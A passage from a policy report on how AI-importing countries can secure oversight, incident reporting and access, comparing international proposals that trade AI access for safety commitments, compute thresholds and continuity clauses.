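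A demand has a better chance of succeeding if several governments make it together. In October Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his and other governments had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. OpenAI promised to alert those affected as soon as it was confident that something had happened, but set no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. OpenAI also said it would welcome common international standards, because some governments want a full analysis first and others want to know at once.

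A company that has already built a reporting system for Australia and Singapore could add Zambia cheaply, so small and poorer countries could ask for the same terms. They would still need to name someone to receive the reports.

### Whether importing saves the cost of safety work

Importing AI models spares poorer countries the most expensive safety work. Checking whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen requires rare specialists and secure facilities, and the result would be the same in Malawi as in Britain. Malawi would therefore gain almost nothing by repeating tests that the developer and the British government have already done. It would do better to spend the money on nurses or on installing software updates.

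Importing countries still have to test for themselves anything that depends on local conditions. Foreign developers don't know which Malawian ministries use their models for what, whether the answers make sense in Chichewa, or who should switch to paper records if the service stops. If a supplier's safeguards are good, officials may also assume that someone else has checked these things. This is a plausible danger of dependence, but there is little direct evidence of it.

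Australia's experience only partly supports the opposite claim, that importing models leaves countries unable to notice when one fails. Australia has an AI Safety Institute and a large cyber agency and still noticed nothing, so a poorer country would probably have done no better. But the failure was in Australia's monitoring of its own network, which could have been just as weak if the country had built its own frontier models.

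The Cambridge figures also suggest that a country's wealth matters more than whether it imports its models. OpenAI is used by 79% of financial firms in rich countries and 74% in poorer ones, yet authorities in the rich countries are more than three times as likely to be advanced users of AI. Canada and Japan also import most of their frontier models, and both contributed testers to the network.

Importing makes it harder to notice changes to a hosted model. A ministry cannot inspect an update and may not even know one has happened. Its best defence is to test the model regularly with the same set of local questions.

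### What would give importing countries real oversight

The cheapest improvement is routine testing in local languages. Running the network's 699 prompts on two models produces 1,398 answers. If a person needs three minutes to judge each answer, testing one language takes about 70 hours, or two working weeks. Translation and a second judge might triple the time, but in many countries the work would still cost less than a single AI chip. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so the three governments could share one team and one set of prompts.

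Testers can do most of this testing through ordinary hosted access on the day a model comes out. They would need free access, a promise that the company won't close their accounts for asking about crimes, and a named person at the company who must respond to their findings. Even a small country could realistically request these terms, because none of them requires the company to hand over model weights or secrets.

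Testing before release is more valuable, because the developer can still fix or delay the model, but access is much harder to get. The United States and Britain have arrangements for such access, but Singapore, which is rich and ran the network's language tests, signed an agreement with Anthropic in October that gives it no priority access to unreleased models. Kenya is unlikely to do better alone. It could instead ask the British and American institutes to include Kiswahili prompts in the tests they already run. No additional organisation would then hold a dangerous model, and Kenya would learn of a serious gap before release, but it would have to trust those institutes to pass on the results.

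A duty to notify should cover important changes to a model as well as breaches. The time limit should start when the company first has good reason to suspect an incident. OpenAI's promise to report once it is "confident" would have allowed much of its 30-day delay over Medicare. Governments would be better off getting a short warning within days, so that they can check their systems, and a full account later.

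Somebody also has to record failures that companies don't report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes that countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America lead a review of how AI has helped and harmed people there after its release. It argues that many of these harms are poorly documented. Such a review could start with questions that most financial authorities have not yet asked their banks: which models they use, what they use them for, and what has gone wrong.

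## Proposals to trade access for safety commitments

A government like Zambia's can make only modest requests of AI companies today, such as free access for testers or prompt warning of a breach. Several researchers propose a much larger exchange, in which supplier countries would share AI and importing countries would accept safety rules in return. The proposals differ on who would enforce the rules.

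### Four designs

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement whose members would get access to AI in return for regulating frontier AI on their own territory and helping to keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so together they could offer AI to members and deny it to everyone else. The members that gain most from AI would have to pay for programmes that help the others. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

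A central organisation would write the standards. Its experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another. A country that failed to comply would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier chips and models. O'Keefe admits that the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government might regulate its national champion too leniently or build frontier AI itself. The threat of expulsion would also be much weaker if China made its own advanced chips and did not join.

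*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce common AI standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that their laws meet the standards and their regulators enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products containing AI from uncertified ones, and could also ban chip sales to them. Certification might require a country to write these bans into its own law. The bans would then apply by default, and a government would need to make a political effort to avoid enforcing them.

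Each country would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. A country without enough trained staff could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. Trager and colleagues also want the organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology, but they say much less about this than about the trade bans. They note that a country would probably need a certificate to buy chips, but that having one would not guarantee access. The United States could, for example, still refuse to sell chips to Bolivia after Bolivia had passed every required law.

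*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes a binding treaty that covers only loss of control over advanced AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The treaty would apply to models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and are far more capable than earlier ones. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports, and decide everything else for themselves. Daniel Stauffacher, of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, models the proposal on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system and mostly left other banks to national regulators.

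Stauffacher thinks most countries would reject such a treaty if the leaders seemed to be "pulling up the ladder behind them", so he proposes negotiating access at the same time. Development banks and aid agencies would pay for regional computing centres, for adapting open models to local needs, and for fully open models like Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights.

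*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution of AI profits, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety" and sets out what recipient countries need to have in place first. Preparation makes sense, since a ministry without engineers can neither use a model well nor secure it. But the poorest countries would wait longest for access if suppliers withheld it until these prerequisites were met.

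The other three designs compare as follows.

| | O'Keefe | Trager and colleagues | Stauffacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who offers what | The United States and its allies: models, computing capacity, training, cash | Certified countries: trade in AI products and chips | Development banks and aid agencies: open models, shared computing, training |
| What recipients promise | To regulate frontier AI and keep high-risk systems from non-members | To license large models and data centres, and shut out uncertified products | To obey a treaty on extreme risks |
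| How others check | Inspections by experts and by other members | The organisation assesses the country, whose regulator checks companies | Voluntary shared tests and incident reports |
| What follows a breach | Expulsion, and loss of chips and models | Loss of the certificate and the trade that depends on it | Left to the treaty's negotiators |

### How much each design asks of importing countries

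The training threshold largely determines whether an importing country would have to do anything. If, as assumed earlier for the American chip caps, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in about a month. A data centre of that size in Malaysia or India could therefore train a model that needed a licence under the certification plan. The same chips would take almost eight years to reach 10^26, the bottom of Stauffacher's range, so his treaty would hardly affect most low- and middle-income countries.

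Other researchers would set the threshold for oversight much lower. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals that start at 10^21 operations, which one H100 could perform in a month. Under those proposals, a university laboratory in Nairobi with one such chip would need oversight.

Importing countries can easily accept a high threshold, but suppliers then have little reason to offer them anything in return. Lowering the threshold gives importing countries more to offer but means regulating a lot of harmless research. Any fixed threshold will go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, which would be impossible under a treaty that required dozens of parliaments to approve each change. Stauffacher proposes that a United Nations panel of scientists review the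 thresholds regularly instead.

### What governments have done

A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created that panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. The Assembly passed two earlier resolutions in 2024, one linking AI to sustainable development and the other on building AI capacity (Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang of Fudan University, *The Differentiated Global South*, 2026). None of the three makes access to AI conditional on safety duties. The Assembly controls no chips or models, so supplier countries would have to carry out any bargain made there.

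The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) recommended that the Dialogue produce a common framework for testing frontier models, with agreed risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Developers would do most of that work, and importing countries would learn more about the models they buy. Stauffacher wants governments to use the Dialogue to make the full trade of access for limits on extreme risks.

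India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, following earlier summits in the series in Britain, South Korea and France. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre credits India with putting developing countries' needs at the centre of the discussion, and hopes that the UN panel and Dialogue will connect the summits to other talks. Its approval is not surprising, since it is an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

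Before the summit, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had urged India to add a clause to the final declaration committing signatories to open-weight models, representative data and responsible licensing. It suggested that India's national supercomputers could host multilingual models and provide free computing credits to partner countries. The shared technology would include safety standards, but the initiative did not propose that recipients accept inspections or limits in return. Its framework includes non-proliferation, so it may have thought a summit was more likely to adopt an offer of access than a bargain.

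Governments have pledged little money so far. Dennis and colleagues cite $100 million announced in 2024 through the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, an American initiative, for capacity building and wider access in developing countries. That would buy about 3,300 H100 chips at $30,000 each, or cover a tenth of the cost of the stalled Kenyan data centre. In July 2026, Cai and Guan were still recommending a multilateral fund for building AI capacity, and Stauffacher was asking development banks to treat open models as public infrastructure.

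The American chip deals in the Gulf are closer to conditional access than anything agreed at the UN. G42 and Qatar accepted security conditions in exchange for chips. But those conditions mainly protect the chips and model weights, and the deals don't involve low- or middle-income countries.

### Why importing countries rarely bargain together

Importing countries would get better terms if they negotiated as one group. More than half of the main chatbots' users in 2025 lived in developing countries, so no supplier would want to lose that market. Cai and Guan, who sort these countries into four types, think they are unlikely to form an organised "third pole" soon because they differ too much in what they can do and what they want.

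| Type | Examples | What the government mainly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | AI that serves development goals |
| Rule-balancing | The Southeast Asian group ASEAN | Compatibility with outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Its own technology and regulations |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | A place in existing regional and global institutions |

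Countries would view a trade of AI access for safety commitments differently. Fiji might gladly adopt ready-made rules, since it has few officials to write its own. India would resist any limit on its national models. An African government that wants AI for clinics and farms may care much more about who pays for the electricity than about training thresholds.

Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. These issues all concern access or usefulness rather than commitments to reduce catastrophic risk. If they are right, importing countries are most likely to cooperate in asking for better access and more useful AI, and suppliers would have to raise safety commitments themselves. Cai and Guan work at Fudan University, and China gains influence when other countries adopt its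 open models, but their forecast fits earlier events. Developing countries united over drug patents and pandemic vaccines, where they wanted the same thing.

*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School, is more hopeful. It analyses 327 policy documents from the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20, and finds a "third path" of practical cooperation amid the rivalry of the great powers. It says these forums represent 62% of the world economy, but the United States and China belong to both APEC and the G20, so that figure greatly overstates what importing countries could bring to a negotiation. Joint policy documents are also a weak guide to whether governments would turn down a good offer from Washington or Beijing.

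Some countries might do better as brokers between the rival suppliers than as members of a bloc. South Korea makes chips that the AI industry needs, Singapore has led joint testing with other countries' safety institutes, and India has a market that American companies want to sell in. Each could take a proposal to both sides and expect them to consider it. But only India is a middle-income country, and its interests often differ from those of poorer ones. In 2008, for example, it accepted an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules that no other country received. If an American company offered India early access to its models, Indian negotiators would have to decide how hard to press for Malawi's access as well.

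### The value of a promise not to build

Malawi has no prospect of training a frontier model, so a promise from Malawi not to train one would make nobody safer today. If the United States paid for that promise with subsidised AI, it might gain some goodwill, a vote at the UN and an example to show other countries, but it could probably get those for less money.

The promise could become more valuable as training gets cheaper. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. Dennis and colleagues report that a single training run may cost as much as $1 billion in computing power by 2027. If the trend continued, an equally capable model would cost $100 million to train in 2029, $10 million in 2031 and $1 million in 2033. Many governments could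 afford the 2031 price, although they would also need good engineers and data. A promise that does not restrict Kenya today might therefore do so within a decade. Suppliers have a reason to ask for the promise early, because a government will give up a future option more readily than a laboratory it has already built.

But Kenya could probably download such a model long before it could afford to train one. In recent tests, the best open-weight models were three to eight months behind the frontier. As long as developers keep releasing models at that pace, a promise not to train one prevents very little. A promise about use would be more useful. For example, Kenya could promise to stop its data centres from running models stripped of their safeguards, and to investigate whoever removed them.

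A country's promise not to build its own models would matter most for a capability that every leading developer had agreed to withhold, such as expert help with designing pathogens, because one country with $10 million and a few dozen engineers could then cause the agreement to fail. Promises from the many countries that might acquire those resources would be very valuable, but only if someone could verify them. A $10 million training run uses far fewer chips than today's frontier training, so inspectors would find it much harder to detect.

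### What importing countries could offer now

Countries that host large data centres can already offer suppliers useful oversight. The American rule of November 2026 mainly requires exporters to find out who owns a data centre's customers. A Malaysian regulator with the licensing powers that Trager and colleagues describe could go further by asking what a customer is training, sending inspectors into the building and ordering the operator to stop, whatever the customer's nationality. Suppliers can't easily do this from abroad, so they have reason to pay for it, perhaps by training the inspectors and covering their salaries.

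Most low-income countries have few data centres to regulate. Cai and Guan count about 260 in all of Africa, less than 6% of the American total. Hosting is also dangerous in wartime. According to Stauffacher, attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 because the computers there supported one side's military operations, and the outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that were not fighting. A host country could reasonably ask suppliers to keep military work out of its data centres as part of what it receives in return for regulating them.

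Importing countries could also help enforce safety rules on suppliers. Under the certification plan, the United States and China would need certificates too. If India, Brazil and Indonesia closed their markets to AI from uncertified countries, developers in a country with weak safety laws would lose many customers. An importing country's promise to exclude such AI would therefore directly affect how companies build frontier models, unlike a promise not to build its own.

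That promise would be hard to keep. An Indian bank that ran on an uncertified American model would have to replace it, and the United States might retaliate by cutting off India's supply of chips. The threat would be credible only if at least one main supplier had already joined, so that buyers had an alternative. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

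### Objections from suppliers

O'Keefe warns that a recipient country could break the agreement and "still walk away with shared assets", such as chips and model weights. Canada had this problem with the CIRUS reactor it supplied to India. Suppliers could instead offer hosted access and rented computing capacity, which they can cut off after a breach. The country would still keep what its engineers had learned, but that would be a much smaller loss to the supplier than losing control of model weights.

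Some also fear losing their lead. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap between the leader and a follower, drawing the follower into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. This is a serious objection to sharing training methods with a country close to the frontier, but it hardly applies to giving Ghana's hospitals cheaper access to a finished model. Sharing could even reduce racing if a country that expected a reliable share of the benefits decided a risky national project was not worth the money.

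Another fear is that rivals would use inspections to learn how frontier laboratories work. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that each country's own regulator oversee its companies, while the international organisation assesses the regulator. This protects secrets, but outsiders would have to trust American and Chinese agencies' accounts of their own countries' companies.

### Objections from recipients

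Many recipients suspect that safety conditions would serve other purposes. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of a supplier barring a country from developing competing models or requiring it to use one company's cloud service. There is a precedent in climate policy, where many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism came with restrictive patent and licence terms that made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology to local needs. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that companies develop AI and governments regulate it within existing imbalances of power, and that American rivalry with China strongly influences who benefits.

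One reply is to limit the conditions to extreme risks and apply them to everyone. Stauffacher proposes basing every duty on what a model can do, so that the same rule covers American, Chinese and open models. This approach would clearly allow a ban on helping people make pathogens, but not a requirement to remove Huawei equipment. Cai and Guan also propose that governments add contract clauses that prevent a supplier from locking them in.

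Rules that formally apply to every country can still mostly burden weaker ones. Most of the countries that the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body that partly inspired the certification plan, has publicly listed for weak controls are low- and middle-income. Trager and colleagues would give countries behind the AI frontier seats on the new organisation's board and help with monitoring. The seats would matter most if those countries could vote on whether the United States kept its certificate.

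Recipients may also doubt that suppliers have anything useful to offer. Kenya usually needs no American licence to buy chips, and anyone there can download an open model. Permission to use AI is therefore worth little to Kenya, and a supplier would have to offer money, better models than the market provides, or a guarantee of continued service. Deliberate sharing could still make AI more affordable. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of a leading model cost $18, about 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But prices have been falling quickly, so a subsidy that looks generous when negotiated may be worth very little by the time it starts.

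Recipients worry most that suppliers will withdraw access. Suppliers want to be able to do so after a breach, but that ability also lets them withdraw access without one. O'Keefe wants benefits that empower recipients and are robust to their defection, but hosted access is safe for the supplier because the recipient does not control it. If an order like the one of June 2026 had covered every model, a country that had accepted inspections in return for Claude or ChatGPT would have lost that access in an evening.

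ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for a group of research institutes that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. A continuity clause might let a supplier suspend a dangerous new model at once but require it to keep older models running for a year, with neutral arbitrators deciding whether a breach has occurred. The clause would work only if the supplier's government obeyed the arbitrators. Courts in the supplier's country could help enforce it if that country wrote it into law.

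An international body could also keep AI in reserve for countries that lose access to their usual supplier. Ho and colleagues propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would distribute advanced AI much as Gavi distributes vaccines. They compare it to the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a stock of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. The AI equivalent might be an older but capable model that the partnership runs on its own computers. If Ghana lost access in a dispute over tariffs, its ministries could switch to the reserve within days. Suppliers would have to accept that weights could be stolen from one more place, though thieves would gain less from an older model than from a new one.

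Governments have reason to provide some kinds of access without asking for safety commitments in return. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to help prevent collisions in space. Sharing repairs for flaws in banking software used in many countries is similar. If the United States withheld these repairs until Bangladesh signed a safety agreement, it would leave its own banks exposed during the negotiations.
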